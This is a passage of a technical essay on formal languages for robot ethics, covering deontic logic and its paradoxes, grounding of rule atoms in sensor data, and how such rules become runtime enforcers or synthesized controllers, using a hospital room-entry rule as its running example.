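# Formal languages for robot ethics: what they must express and how they become working controllers

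## From a written code to a motor command

Formal languages for robot ethics are notations for writing ethical and legal rules that a program can evaluate and a robot can act on. They belong to machine ethics, the part of AI research that tries to build moral constraints into machines. Its researchers first met to discuss this at a symposium in 2005. Much of the mathematics is older. Philosophers had worked on logics of duty for decades, and computer scientists and control engineers already had methods for checking programs and keeping moving machines within safe limits.

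Ethical codes are hard to turn into robot controllers because the two have almost no vocabulary in common. A hospital policy uses words such as consent, dignity and emergency. The laws of war depend on necessity and on how much harm to civilians is excessive. A controller receives laser distances, joint angles and images as grids of numbers, and it sends out wheel speeds and joint torques many times a second.

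The process starts with the doctrine, which is the ethical code in ordinary language. An author rewrites the doctrine as a constraint representation, which a program can evaluate. Engineers then turn that representation into something the robot executes, such as a filter on its actions or a term in its control law. This last step is called compilation, by analogy with turning source code into machine code.

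### The room rule

A small example already contains most of the difficulties of a real code. Suppose a robot carries supplies around a hospital ward, and the ward has one policy for it:

> Do not enter a patient's room without consent. In an emergency you may. If you have entered wrongly, leave within 30 seconds.

A code can give an action three basic statuses: obligatory, forbidden and permitted. Logicians usually define the other two from obligation. If $O(A)$ means that A is obligatory, then A is forbidden when there is a duty not to do it, $O(\neg A)$, and permitted when there is no such duty, $\neg O(\neg A)$. A logic with operators of this kind is called a deontic logic, and Georg Henrik von Wright published the first plausible one in 1951.

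The room rule begins with a conditional prohibition. The emergency clause is a permission that acts as an exception, lifting the ban without requiring the robot to enter. A robot that waits in the corridor during a cardiac arrest therefore does not violate this rule. The 30-second clause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises because the robot has broken another one.

These distinctions also matter in engineering. A device that can only block actions can enforce the ban on entering but not the duty to leave, because a robot that stands still in the wrong room breaks that duty.

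### The layers of a robot controller

Most robots divide the work of control by speed. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes the same arrangement in the Apollo missions, aircraft and modern robots. Slow layers at the top make complicated decisions, fast layers at the bottom run simple formulas, and the layers communicate only through fixed interfaces. A planner passes down a reference trajectory, the course the robot should follow, and the controller passes back the error between that course and the robot's actual motion. A layer can therefore apply a rule only if its interface carries the information the rule depends on. If the trajectory is a list of positions, the controller below cannot distinguish entering a room with consent from entering it by the same path without consent.

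Perception turns raw sensor readings into estimates of where the robot is and what is near it. Every other layer depends on these estimates, and some rules can take effect in the perception layer itself. Nav2, an open-source navigation system for mobile robots, has a map filter that switches a function on or off inside a marked zone. Such a filter can enforce a privacy rule without changing how the robot moves. The announcement, *New Binary Costmap Filter*, demonstrates this on a hospital map, where the robot stops publishing camera images inside the zone and resumes outside it.

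The deliberative layer plans tasks. Following a survey by Ingrand and Ghallab, *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy* (2022) lists the layer's functions as planning, acting, monitoring, observing, reasoning about goals, and learning. The layer works with statements such as "the tray is at bed 4" and can change the robot's task, for example by postponing a delivery or sending the robot to knock and wait for an answer. A term like consent fits naturally in this layer, but the layer does not handle distances in centimetres or times in milliseconds.

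Below it, the motion planner takes a goal and a map and computes a path. In Nav2, the planner can use a map of the whole environment, according to the documentation page *Navigation Servers*. The program that follows the path uses a local map and outputs a control effort for the robot's base, by default 20 times a second in Nav2's source code.

The low-level controller comes last. One example in ROS, the Robot Operating System on which Nav2 runs, converts the desired velocity of the robot's body into commands for its wheels. It can limit speed and acceleration, and it stops the robot automatically when commands stop arriving. Without help from higher layers, it can do little more than this to enforce an ethical code. On more complex machines, such as walking robots, Matni and colleagues say the low-level control loop runs at 1,000 cycles a second or more, so its computations must be quick.

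The differences in speed affect how often a rule is checked. In *HALO* (2026), a system for humanoid robots that collaborate with people, a path planner sets the route once per episode, a learned policy issues motion commands twice a second, and a whole-body controller tracks those commands 50 times a second. Each command is held constant until the next, so a rule that only the learned policy checks can go unchecked for half a second. In that time, a robot walking at one metre per second moves half a metre, which is enough to cross a threshold.

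Some newer robots use one learned model for much of the upper part of this stack. The model in *HWAM* (2026) takes camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own joint state, and generates a reference motion that a separate controller tracks. Contact with objects and the robot's own dynamics can make the actual motion differ from the reference, so the robot may still break a rule that the reference satisfied. *WB-WAM* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid in which the predicted body motion passes through a tracking controller while the predicted hand positions go directly to the finger joints, so a check inside that controller would not cover the hands.

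### Atoms and grounding

An atom is the smallest statement in a formal rule that can be true or false. The room rule needs at least three atoms, *in room*, *consent* and *emergency*, along with a clock. The ban and its exception then mean roughly that the robot must never enter the room while *consent* and *emergency* are both false.

Grounding means deciding from sensor data whether an atom is true. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis on verifiable robots, treats a grounded atom as a function that takes the physical state of the robot and its surroundings and returns true or false. Matni and colleagues write the same idea for all the atoms at once, as a labelling function

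$$L: \mathcal{X} \to 2^{AP}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of physical states the robot may be in, $AP$ is the list of atoms, and $L(x)$ is the collection of atoms that are true in state $x$. For a robot that stands beside a bed with the patient's agreement on a quiet afternoon, $L(x)$ is {*in room*, *consent*}.

The parts of that one line of notation require very different amounts of work. *In room* is mostly geometry, but even that causes trouble for planners that divide the floor into cells. Ideally, as Matni and colleagues explain, the same atoms are true at every point in a cell, but a coarse grid may break this condition. For example, a cell that straddles the doorway is only partly in the room. The robot may lose a strip of usable corridor if the planner counts that cell as inside, or put a wheel over the threshold if the planner counts it as outside.

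*Consent* can't be computed from geometry, so the robot has to rely on a proxy, which might be a patient record, a button by the door or a spoken answer. Sometimes the proxy gives no reading. Many planners treat any fact absent from their list as false, and Quartey warns against confusing this convention with perception, since failing to detect a book is no evidence that there is no book. The convention is cautious for *consent*, because the robot stays out unless consent is recorded, but for *emergency* it keeps the robot out of a room where a patient has collapsed and nobody has pressed the alarm. Even when a sensor does return an answer, it is sometimes wrong, at a rate that experimenters can measure.

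"Entered wrongly" poses a different problem because the robot can't determine it from current sensor readings. It has to store the time it entered and whether *consent* or *emergency* was true at that moment.

The action side of a rule needs a similar translation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule language in which conditions are statements that a program can evaluate and obligations are actions that the robot can execute. Someone must therefore spell out "respect the patient's privacy" as an action, such as closing the door or turning the camera away, before it can be an obligation.

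### Where a rule can take effect

Once the atoms have values, the rule still has to change something in the robot. Designers have put rules in at least six places.

| Place | What the rule acts on | The room rule in that place |
|---|---|---|
| A proof before acting | The decision to start an action | The robot enters only after a program has proved from the rules and the known facts that entering is permissible |
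| A filter on proposed actions | An action that another program has already chosen | The filter blocks "enter" while *consent* and *emergency* are both false |
| The mission plan | The order of tasks and the branches between them | "Ask for consent" comes before "enter", with a separate branch for a refusal |
| The search for a path | The routes that the planner considers | The room counts as an obstacle until *consent* or *emergency* becomes true |
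| The control law | Speeds and torques at each instant | The permitted speed towards the doorway shrinks to zero as the robot approaches |
| The prompt of a language model | The text from which the model generates a plan or an action | The rule appears in ordinary English, and nothing in the prompt itself guarantees that the output will conform |

Where a rule is applied in the software changes what the robot does, even when the rule is a plain ban on entering an area. Nav2's tutorial *Navigating with Keepout Zones* gives an example in which the user paints the forbidden area black on a copy of the robot's map. If only the planner's global map includes the zone, the planner finds paths around it. If only the local map includes it, the robot will not enter, but the planned path may still run through the zone, so the robot can reach the edge with a path it cannot follow. The tutorial generally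 recommends putting the zone in both maps, but notes that sometimes leaving it out of the local map lets a robot that has clipped a corner of the zone drive in and out quickly. The room rule has the same tension, since a strict ban applied close to the motors can make it harder for the robot to leave.

The painted map preserves little of the doctrine. It holds one number per cell and cannot represent *consent* or *emergency*, so another program has to switch the zone on and off. Values between free and forbidden mark areas the robot should preferably avoid. They penalize a route without prohibiting it, so a planner may well cross such an area if the detour around it is long enough.

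Path search and control law also differ in how they handle the time between decisions. Matni and colleagues consider a planner that keeps a robot within safe limits at each of the planner's time steps. This does not guarantee that the robot stays within those limits between steps, so the researchers add the same limits to the fast control law.

### Runtime enforcement and synthesis

Runtime enforcement means checking and changing the robot's actions while it operates. De Sanctis and colleagues distinguish it from runtime verification, which detects violations but does not correct them. For the room rule, an enforcer would evaluate the atoms on every cycle, block the robot from crossing the threshold when neither *consent* nor *emergency* is true, and order it out if it is inside when it should not be. An enforcer can be added to a robot whose other software nobody fully understands, including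 a learned policy, provided that it can read the relevant atoms and override the relevant commands. However, it may intervene too late. If the robot is seven metres inside a large room and moves at 0.2 metres per second, it covers only six metres in 30 seconds, so no order from the enforcer can get it out in time.

Synthesis means building a controller automatically from a formal specification, so that the controller satisfies the specification by construction. Matni and colleagues state the problem as finding a policy $u$, a function from the robot's state to its control input, such that

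$$\xi(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u}) \models \varphi, \qquad \dot{x}_t = f(x_t, u(x_t)), \qquad x_t \in \mathcal{X},\; u_t \in \mathcal{U} \;\text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the specification, $\xi$ is the record of which atoms are true and which inputs the controller applies as the robot moves, and $\models$ means "satisfies". The function $f$ describes how the robot responds to its inputs, and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of inputs that its motors allow. Quartey contrasts synthesis with model checking, which checks whether an existing model satisfies the specification. For the slow robot in the large room, a synthesis program with an accurate model could find before deployment that no controller meets the 30-second limit from seven metres inside. It could then build a controller that never lets the robot go that deep without consent, or report that the task is impossible. Synthesis requires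 someone to supply $f$ and $L$, and its guarantee holds only as far as they are accurate.

### Two separate questions

Quartey notes that any correct-by-construction plan is correct only relative to its specification, its grounding and its model of the robot's actions. The specification may not express what people meant, and the robot's execution may not follow the model. For an ethical code, these gaps raise two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the formal rule means the same as the doctrine, and whether the robot does what the formal rule requires.

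A formula can look right and still differ from the doctrine. Quartey gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the fridge. The obvious formula requires a kitchen visit with a fridge visit at that time or later, but it also allows the robot to go to the fridge before it has been to the kitchen. If the instructor meant to rule that out, the formula is wrong, even if the controller follows it exactly. The room rule has a similar gap because it restricts only entering, so a robot that came in with consent can stay after the patient has told it to go. Most nurses would call that a violation. Finding such gaps takes people who know the doctrine and can test the formal rule against cases, because testing the motors won't reveal them.

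Whether the robot does what the formal rule requires is an engineering question, which proofs, simulations and measurements can help answer. Even if every nurse on the ward approves of a rule, it will fail if the robot's estimate of its position is half a metre off.

Grounding affects both whether the robot follows its formal rule and whether that rule captures the written code. Suppose the rule lets a robot enter only with *consent*, and a programmer sets *consent* to true whenever the patient has not objected. If the microphone misses an objection and the robot enters, it has broken its formal rule. If the microphone works but the patient is asleep, the robot can follow the formal rule and still enter without the patient's consent.

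## What the language must be able to say

A formal rule can match its doctrine only if its language can express what the doctrine means. The simplest logic of duty mishandles many sentences that any nurse would understand, and these failures show what a robot's language must add.

### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic, or SDL, adds one operator to ordinary propositional logic. The formula $O(P)$ reads "it ought to be that P", where P describes some state of affairs. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out its axioms:

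- Tautologies: every formula that is true whatever its atoms are, such as $P \lor \neg P$.
- Distribution: $O(P \to Q) \to (O(P) \to O(Q))$. If it ought to be that P implies Q, and P ought to be, then Q ought to be.
- No conflict: $O(P) \to \neg O(\neg P)$. If P ought to be, its opposite is not also a duty.

The logic has two rules of inference. Modus ponens derives Q from P and $P \to Q$. The other rule derives $O(P)$ from any theorem P. It applies only to what logic alone can prove, so the fact that a robot is in a room does not show that it ought to be there.

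The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* explains the usual interpretation, which uses possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. A world is acceptable if nobody in it violates the duties in force. $O(P)$ is true when P holds in every acceptable world, and P is permitted when it holds in at least one.

It follows that whenever P logically implies Q, a duty that P implies a duty that Q. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that, under this rule, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Likewise, a robot with a duty to close the door has a duty to close the door or film the patient. The original duty still stands, so a program that tracks all the duties still has to close the door. But a planner given only the derived duty as its goal could satisfy it by filming the patient.

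Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) is a more serious problem for standard deontic logic (SDL). Suppose it ought to be that the robot helps a patient who has fallen. "The robot helps and the patient has fallen" implies that the patient has fallen. In SDL, whatever is implied by something that ought to be also ought to be, so SDL proves that the patient ought to have fallen.

### Agents, actions and quantifiers

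SDL has no place for the person or machine that has the duty. Consider whether a patient signs a consent form. The decision is hers, so the robot ought not to bring it about that she signs, and it ought not to bring it about that she doesn't. If P means "she signs", the nearest SDL formulas are $O(\neg P)$ and $O(\neg\neg P)$, which contradict each other. With $[r]P$ for "the robot sees to it that P", the two duties become

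$$O(\neg[r]P) \land O(\neg[r]\neg P)$$

and the robot can satisfy both by leaving her alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a stranger who has no business deciding whether your child is disciplined.

Bringsjord and colleagues use a logic by the philosopher John Horty that has one operator for "the agent sees to it that P" and another for "the agent ought to see to it that P". They insist that the second does not mean "it ought to be that the agent sees to it that P", although many deontic logicians define an agent's duties that way. Either approach gives the action its own place in the formula, as the consent form requires.

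The language must also be able to express impersonal duties, which require a result no matter who brings it about. Suppose a nurse closes the door before the robot gets to it. This fulfills a duty that the door be closed, but if the duty was that the robot close the door, the robot has violated it, and a program that took the formula literally might open the door to close it again.

Rules also have to cover more than one robot and one patient. Asimov's first law, from a short story of 1942, says that a robot may not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Writing $O_x$ for "x ought to see to it that", Bringsjord and colleagues give the sort of formula it needs:

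$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall p\,\big((\mathit{Robot}(x) \land \mathit{Human}(y)) \to (\mathit{Injurious}(p,y) \to O_x \neg p)\big)$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for all", and $p$ ranges over states of affairs, which takes the formula beyond the logic used in the paper's hospital example. Read literally, the formula gives every robot a duty to prevent every injury to every human, including injuries on other continents. The English can be read more narrowly, because a robot can hardly "allow" an injury it could not have stopped.

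In the room rule, a single atom *consent* doesn't specify whose consent was given, so agreement from the patient in room 4 could let the robot into room 5. On a ward with twenty fixed rooms, a programmer can write the rule out twenty times. Quantifiers avoid the copying, but they also require the programmer to decide whether the robot needs consent from both patients in a shared room or from either one, which the policy leaves open.

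### Exceptions and priorities

Let $e$ stand for "the robot enters", $c$ for *consent* and $m$ for *emergency*. A direct translation of the first two clauses of the room rule is

$$\neg c \to O(\neg e), \qquad m \to \neg O(\neg e).$$

If a patient collapses before anyone has asked for her consent, $\neg c$ and $m$ are both true. The prohibition then yields $O(\neg e)$ and the emergency clause yields $\neg O(\neg e)$, which is a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction implies every formula, so a theorem prover with these rules could prove, during an emergency, that any action is permissible.

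Writing the exception into the prohibition, as $(\neg c \land \neg m) \to O(\neg e)$, fixes the problem for one exception only. The ward's staff will think of others, such as a fire or a patient with dementia who has wandered into someone else's room, and each time someone has to reopen the original rule and check that it still means what it did. The new version also prohibits entry only after the program has established that there is no emergency, so the ban lapses whenever the program can't tell.

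A defeasible rule leaves the prohibition as the hospital wrote it. The prohibition applies by default, and a separate priority rule lets the emergency permission override it. A later case, the robot arm whose planner obeys legal rules, uses this kind of logic.

Saving a choking child overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but two promises of equal weight may leave a person with incompatible duties. Similarly, a robot might receive opposite orders about a delivery from two nurses of the same rank. SDL's no-conflict axiom rules out such situations. Deleting the axiom is not enough, because one such conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden in any logic of SDL's general type, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The language has to keep a conflict about one delivery from affecting the rest of the code.

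### Duties after a violation

Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the room rule's 30-second clause. The table shows Bringsjord and colleagues' medical version of Chisholm's four sentences beside a version for the room rule, where $w$ means that the robot has entered a room wrongly and $d$ means that it continues its delivery. The ward has an extra instruction that a robot should continue its delivery if it has not entered a room wrongly.

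| | The surgeon | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| The main duty | $O(s)$: Jones ought to perform the surgery | $O(\neg w)$: the robot ought not to have entered wrongly |
| What goes with keeping it | $O(s \to t)$: it ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he will | $O(\neg w \to d)$: it ought to be that if the robot has not entered wrongly, it continues its delivery |
| What follows from breaking it | $\neg s \to O(\neg t)$: if he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he will | $w \to O(\neg d)$: if the robot has entered wrongly, it ought to break off the delivery and leave |
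| The fact | $\neg s$: he doesn't perform it | $w$: the robot has entered wrongly |

All four sentences in either column can be true together. In SDL they produce a contradiction in a few steps, which for the robot are:

1. By the distribution axiom, $O(\neg w \to d)$ gives $O(\neg w) \to O(d)$.
2. The main duty is $O(\neg w)$, so $O(d)$ follows. The robot ought to continue its delivery.
3. The robot has in fact entered wrongly, so $w \to O(\neg d)$ gives $O(\neg d)$. The robot ought not to continue its delivery.
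4. By the no-conflict axiom, $O(d)$ implies $\neg O(\neg d)$, which contradicts step 3.

Moving the operator doesn't help, because it makes a sentence that was informative in English redundant. If the duty to break off is written as $O(w \to \neg d)$, it follows from the ban on wrongful entry alone, since "not $w$" logically implies "if $w$, then anything". The same ban would also yield a duty to stay all night if the robot has entered wrongly. If the instruction to continue is written as $\neg w \to O(d)$, it follows from the fact that the robot has entered wrongly.

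The room rule causes trouble even without the delivery. A robot that has wrongly entered a room has a duty to leave a wrongly entered room, which it can do only if it has wrongly entered one. In SDL, whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory, so it follows that the robot ought to have entered wrongly. James Forrester published this form of the puzzle in 1984, using the example of a murderer who ought to kill gently if he kills at all.

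Both halves of Chisholm's contradiction come from "detaching" an unconditional duty from a conditional one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* notes. Step 2 uses another duty to do this, and step 3 uses a fact. A robot needs the kind that uses a fact, because it has to act in the situation it is actually in.

Many logicians therefore use a conditional operator $O(B/A)$, "given A, B is obligatory", which is not built from $O$ and an ordinary "if". In José Carmo and Andrew Jones's version (2002), an actual duty follows only when the condition is a settled fact and the robot can still do what the duty requires. Their logic gives two results for the robot in the room: ideally it ought not to have entered, and actually it ought to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two senses, and that it is unclear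 which of them should guide action. An engineer could settle what the robot does by sending the actual duties to the planner and keeping the ideal ones for the incident log, but that wouldn't answer the objection about meaning.

Carmo and Jones also require that the translation of one sentence not depend on how the others are translated. This matters because hospitals add rules one at a time.

The theory of conditional obligation is still unsettled. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (2014) argues that the puzzle has no single solution because it combines several problems. *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* (Won, 2021) presents a new puzzle for the semantics that most theorists thought had escaped the paradox, and proposes distinguishing "ought" as a rule from "ought" as a judgment. Software makes a similar distinction when it stores a rule in a file and computes from it what the robot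 must do now.

Even a robot that never broke a rule would need duties of this kind, because someone else could put it in the wrong situation, for example by pushing it through the door. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that people will create such situations even if robots do not, and that their method makes no provision for them.

### Explicit permission and silence

Logicians call the absence of a prohibition weak permission. Strong permission exists only if a rule grants it, as the emergency clause does. If the ward's code has no rule about photographing the whiteboard in the corridor, the robot has only weak permission to photograph it.

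Standard deontic logic (SDL) can't represent the difference between weak permission, where an action isn't forbidden, and strong permission, where the code explicitly permits it. One of SDL's theorems puts every action into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden or optional. Von Wright objected in 1968 that real codes may have gaps, where the authority has neither commanded, forbidden nor permitted an action. The designer of a robot has to decide what the robot does in a gap. If it needs only weak permission, it may do anything the designer forgot to forbid. If it needs strong permission, it will stop whenever the designer forgot to permit something, which can also be dangerous in a hospital.

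Permissions that offer a choice cause another problem. Suppose a nurse tells the robot that it may take lift A or lift B, meaning that it may take either. In SDL, "A or B is permitted" is true even if only A is permitted, so the robot can't conclude that lift B is allowed. Adding a principle that allows this inference would make every action permitted as soon as one was, because permission to take lift A already implies permission to take lift A or do anything else.

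### Time and deadlines

SDL has no clock. The formula $O(\mathit{leave})$ contains no date, so there is no moment at which a robot that stays in the room has failed to comply. The deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, attaches times to both duties and actions. In the version that Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), in *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, present, the duty operator takes an agent, the time at which the duty holds, the circumstances, and an action with its own time. In simpler notation, the last clause of the room rule becomes

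$$\mathit{wrongEntry}(t) \to O\big(\exists t'\,(t < t' \le t + 30 \,\land\, \mathit{leaves}(t'))\big),$$

where $\exists$ means "there is" and times are in seconds. This formula still has a gap. If the robot is inside after 31 seconds, it has violated the duty and can no longer fulfil it, and nothing in the formula requires it to leave after that. The author needs a further rule, such as leaving as soon as possible and calling a nurse.

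The event calculus inside this logic also represents facts that persist over time. An event can start a fact, which then holds until another event ends it. If a patient's "yes" starts *consent* and her "please go" ends it, a rule can require the robot to leave when consent ends. The rules compiled into automata, discussed later, use temporal operators such as "always" and "eventually" instead of explicit times.

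Dating duties can't resolve every case like Chisholm's paradox. It may help when one duty comes before the other, as the duty not to enter comes before the duty to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such duties are of the same kind and merely in force at different times. But suppose a policy allows no cameras in patients' rooms and requires any camera that is there to have a cover. An uncovered camera violates both parts at the same moment, so dates can't distinguish the two duties.

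### Quantity and proportionality

Many codes compare amounts. The laws of war prohibit attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The doctrine of double effect, an old ethical principle about actions with both good and bad effects, requires among other things that the good clearly outweigh the harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, write that condition as

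$$\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f \in \alpha_I}\mu(f,y) - \sum_{f \in \alpha_T}\mu(f,y)\Big) > \gamma.$$

Here $\alpha_I$ is the set of facts the action makes true and $\alpha_T$ the set it makes false. The function $\mu$ gives the value of a fact at a time, with negative numbers for bad facts, and $H$ is how far ahead the program looks. In their simulations a death has the value −1 and the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. A word like "excessive" doesn't specify these numbers, so whoever chooses them adds something to the doctrine.

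Numerical scores alone are not enough either. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim discuss a system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson that decides whether to report a patient's refusal of a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. Reporting scores +1 for benefit and −2 for the patient's autonomy, and staying silent scores −1 and +2. Hooker and Kim then imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison because this would benefit 10,000 shareholders. To forbid this, the score for violating the manager's autonomy would have to be −10,001, though −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Hooker and Kim see no reason why her autonomy should be worth more when more people gain from violating it.

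The objection works against any program that adds up scores across people. The Andersons' system used its scores to learn a general principle, which refers to degrees of violation and does not add up gains across people. Still, the example shows why a code needs both prohibitions that no total can outweigh and arithmetic for questions about amounts.

### Uncertain and unknown facts

A sound detector may report a 20% chance that a patient has collapsed. If the rule has only a true-or-false atom *emergency*, someone must choose a cut-off probability, and that choice is partly ethical. Suppose that ignoring a real emergency is ten times as bad as intruding without cause. Entering then does less expected harm whenever the probability of an emergency is above one in eleven, or about 9%, but a robot with a 50% cut-off would stay outside at 20%.

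Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty. *Strength Factors* (2017) proposes a system for handling uncertainty in a logic of the same family.

An unknown fact is different from an improbable one, and formal languages treat it differently. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), Brutzman, Blais and colleagues from the Naval Postgraduate School and Raytheon check missions for naval robots in OWL, a language for describing classes of things and their relations. OWL allows for facts missing from its description of the world. They report that a restriction meant to limit the described world can therefore add to it, because the reasoning program infers things nobody had mentioned. On the ward, the restriction "every entry has a consent record" might lead the program to infer that an unlisted record exists, when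 the hospital wanted it to report the record missing.

### Belief and intention

Under some codes, the judgment of an action depends partly on what the agent believes or intends. Ordinary logic handles belief and knowledge badly because it allows a term to be replaced by any other term for the same thing. In an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, a person knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. The owner is Moe. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, a program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the person knows that the killer is Moe, which contradicts the premises. The deontic cognitive event calculus blocks this with special operators for knowledge, belief, desire and intention.

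With a belief operator, the language can distinguish between two robots that broke the room rule by entering without consent. One ignored a refusal, while the other believed it was complying because a faulty button had registered consent. A hospital investigating either incident would want to know which had happened.

Double effect depends on intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's informal version allows an action on these conditions:

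1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its net benefit is greater than the threshold $\gamma$.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather be in a situation where it did not have to act.

They formalise the first four. To test whether the harm is a means to the benefit, the program removes every formula that mentions the things involved in the harm and checks whether the benefit still follows. If it doesn't, the harm is a means. They tried this on two trolley problems. In one, the agent switches a runaway trolley away from two people and onto a track where it kills a third. Without the third person, the switch would still save the two, so the harm is a side effect. In the other, the agent pushes a man in front of the trolley to stop it. Without him, nothing would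 stop the trolley, so the harm is a means and the program rejects the action.

Each scenario used fewer than 40 formulas, and simulating its events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. The means test added about half a second in the switch scenario and much less in the push scenario. A robot could run these computations before it enters a room, but they are too slow for a control loop that runs 20 times a second. The authors call their definition of means far from perfect because it gives unintuitive results when the two effects involve the same object.

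The formula for the first condition also shows how a translation can go wrong. In the text, the condition is that the action must not be forbidden, but the formula appears to have one negation too many. Taken literally, the formula would accept forbidden actions and reject those that the program can prove permissible.

The fifth condition needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would have been the case. The "if" of classical logic can't express one, because it makes every conditional with a false first half true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord leave this condition for future work.

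Intention is the hardest requirement to ground. One paper describes two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do it. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, but the two behave identically, so a checker needs access to their intentions to tell them apart. If a planner receives an explicit goal, that goal can serve as its intention, although people usually mean much more by the word. According to the paper, verification is impossible for a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs. Asking such a system what it intends would mean relying on its honesty.

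Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* that the same calculus has been used to model weakness of will and virtue ethics. They say that logics for ethics place different demands on automated reasoning than logics for time do, and need new proof methods.

### Intelligibility, proof and usability

A language could meet all of these demands and still be useless to a hospital or a navy. Brutzman and colleagues list four criteria that come from two decades of work with robots, including underwater vehicles at sea:

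- Expressiveness: the language can describe real missions in useful detail, including actions, goals, decisions, their order and the constraints on behaviour.
- Relevance and intelligibility: it fits the way military and civilian organisations already direct people, and everyone who develops or uses the robot understands how their own choices affect what it does.
- Provability and tractability: it supports proofs that the robot will behave ethically and, in particular, obey its constraints.
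- Developmental usability: developers can easily use it across different robots and programming languages.

They note that the more expressive a mission description is, the harder it may be to prove anything about it. They abandoned the programming language Prolog as a way to check missions because it was potentially undecidable. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is undecidable in general, and the calculus for double effect contains it. The hospital robots in the next section show the practical drawbacks of expressive logics.

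Some additions to the language complicate automated reasoning more than others. According to Bringsjord and colleagues, Horty's logic of agents is decidable even though it expresses more than SDL. Quantifiers over a fixed list of rooms and patients are also manageable, because a program can replace them with a finite set of cases. Quantifiers over an unlimited domain cause difficulty, but few wards need them. It therefore makes sense to choose the weakest language that can express the ethical code at hand.

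### Doctrine that resists codification

Some philosophers doubt that any language would be enough. Moral particularists hold that a feature that counts for an action in one case can count against it in another, so no list of rules captures good judgment. In 1930, W. D. Ross took the more moderate view that there are general duties, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises, but that when they conflict we have to rely on the judgment of thoughtful people.

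The Andersons' system learned from ethicists' judgments of this kind that a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Someone applying this rule must still decide what counts as "fully autonomous" and "severe", which requires much of the original judgment.

Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their approach is powerless if people can't formulate an ethical code. They recommend against building robots for life-or-death situations where ethicists and computer scientists can't express the governing principles in clear natural language. The Andersons similarly argue that machines should not make choices that ethicists disagree about. Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice.

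Both sides have a point, because one is about which tasks a robot is given and the other is about what it does in unplanned situations. The people who deploy a robot can keep it away from a task, as when a hospital refuses to let one decide who gets the last ventilator. But the robot still needs a default for cases its code does not cover, because the hospital can't guarantee that a delivery robot will never be alone with a patient who falls in the corridor.

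### A checklist for the eight systems

1. Can the language state who must do what, as well as how things ought to be?
2. Can one rule cover all robots, patients and rooms, and keep track of which patient gave consent?
3. Can an exception or a stronger rule override a general one without a contradiction and without a rewrite of the original rule?
4. After a violation, does the robot get a usable duty to repair it, and does the violation stay on record?
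5. Can the code distinguish an explicit permission from silence, and what does the robot do when the code is silent?
6. Can a duty have a deadline, and does anything follow when the deadline passes?
7. Can the code compare amounts of harm and benefit and still contain prohibitions that no amount can outweigh?
8. What happens when a fact is uncertain or unknown?
9. If the doctrine refers to belief or intention, what in the robot do those words correspond to?
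10. Can the people responsible for the doctrine read the formal rule and recognise it as theirs?
11. What can a program prove about the robot's behaviour, and can it finish in the time available?
12. Can ordinary developers write the rules, change them and move them to another robot?
13. Which parts of the doctrine did the authors leave out, and who decides when those parts matter?

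## Hospital robots that must prove an action permissible

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a hospital robot be allowed to act only if a program can prove, in a deontic logic chosen by people, that the action is permissible. The robot must also perform every relevant obligatory action, except where available actions tie or conflict. A robot that never left its charging station would do nothing impermissible, but it would fail this second requirement.

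The researchers wanted proofs because they thought testing was too weak a basis for trust. A robot that succeeds in every trial can still do something terrible on the ward. A valid proof guarantees a true conclusion, but only when its premises are true, and in a hospital many of them come from sensors.

### The code, the concepts and the facts

The method starts with an ethical code in English. The researchers don't favor any one ethical theory and let a hospital combine several, for example by weighing harms against benefits for painkiller doses but applying strict duties to mercy killing. Someone then translates the code into a set of formulas, $\Phi_C$.

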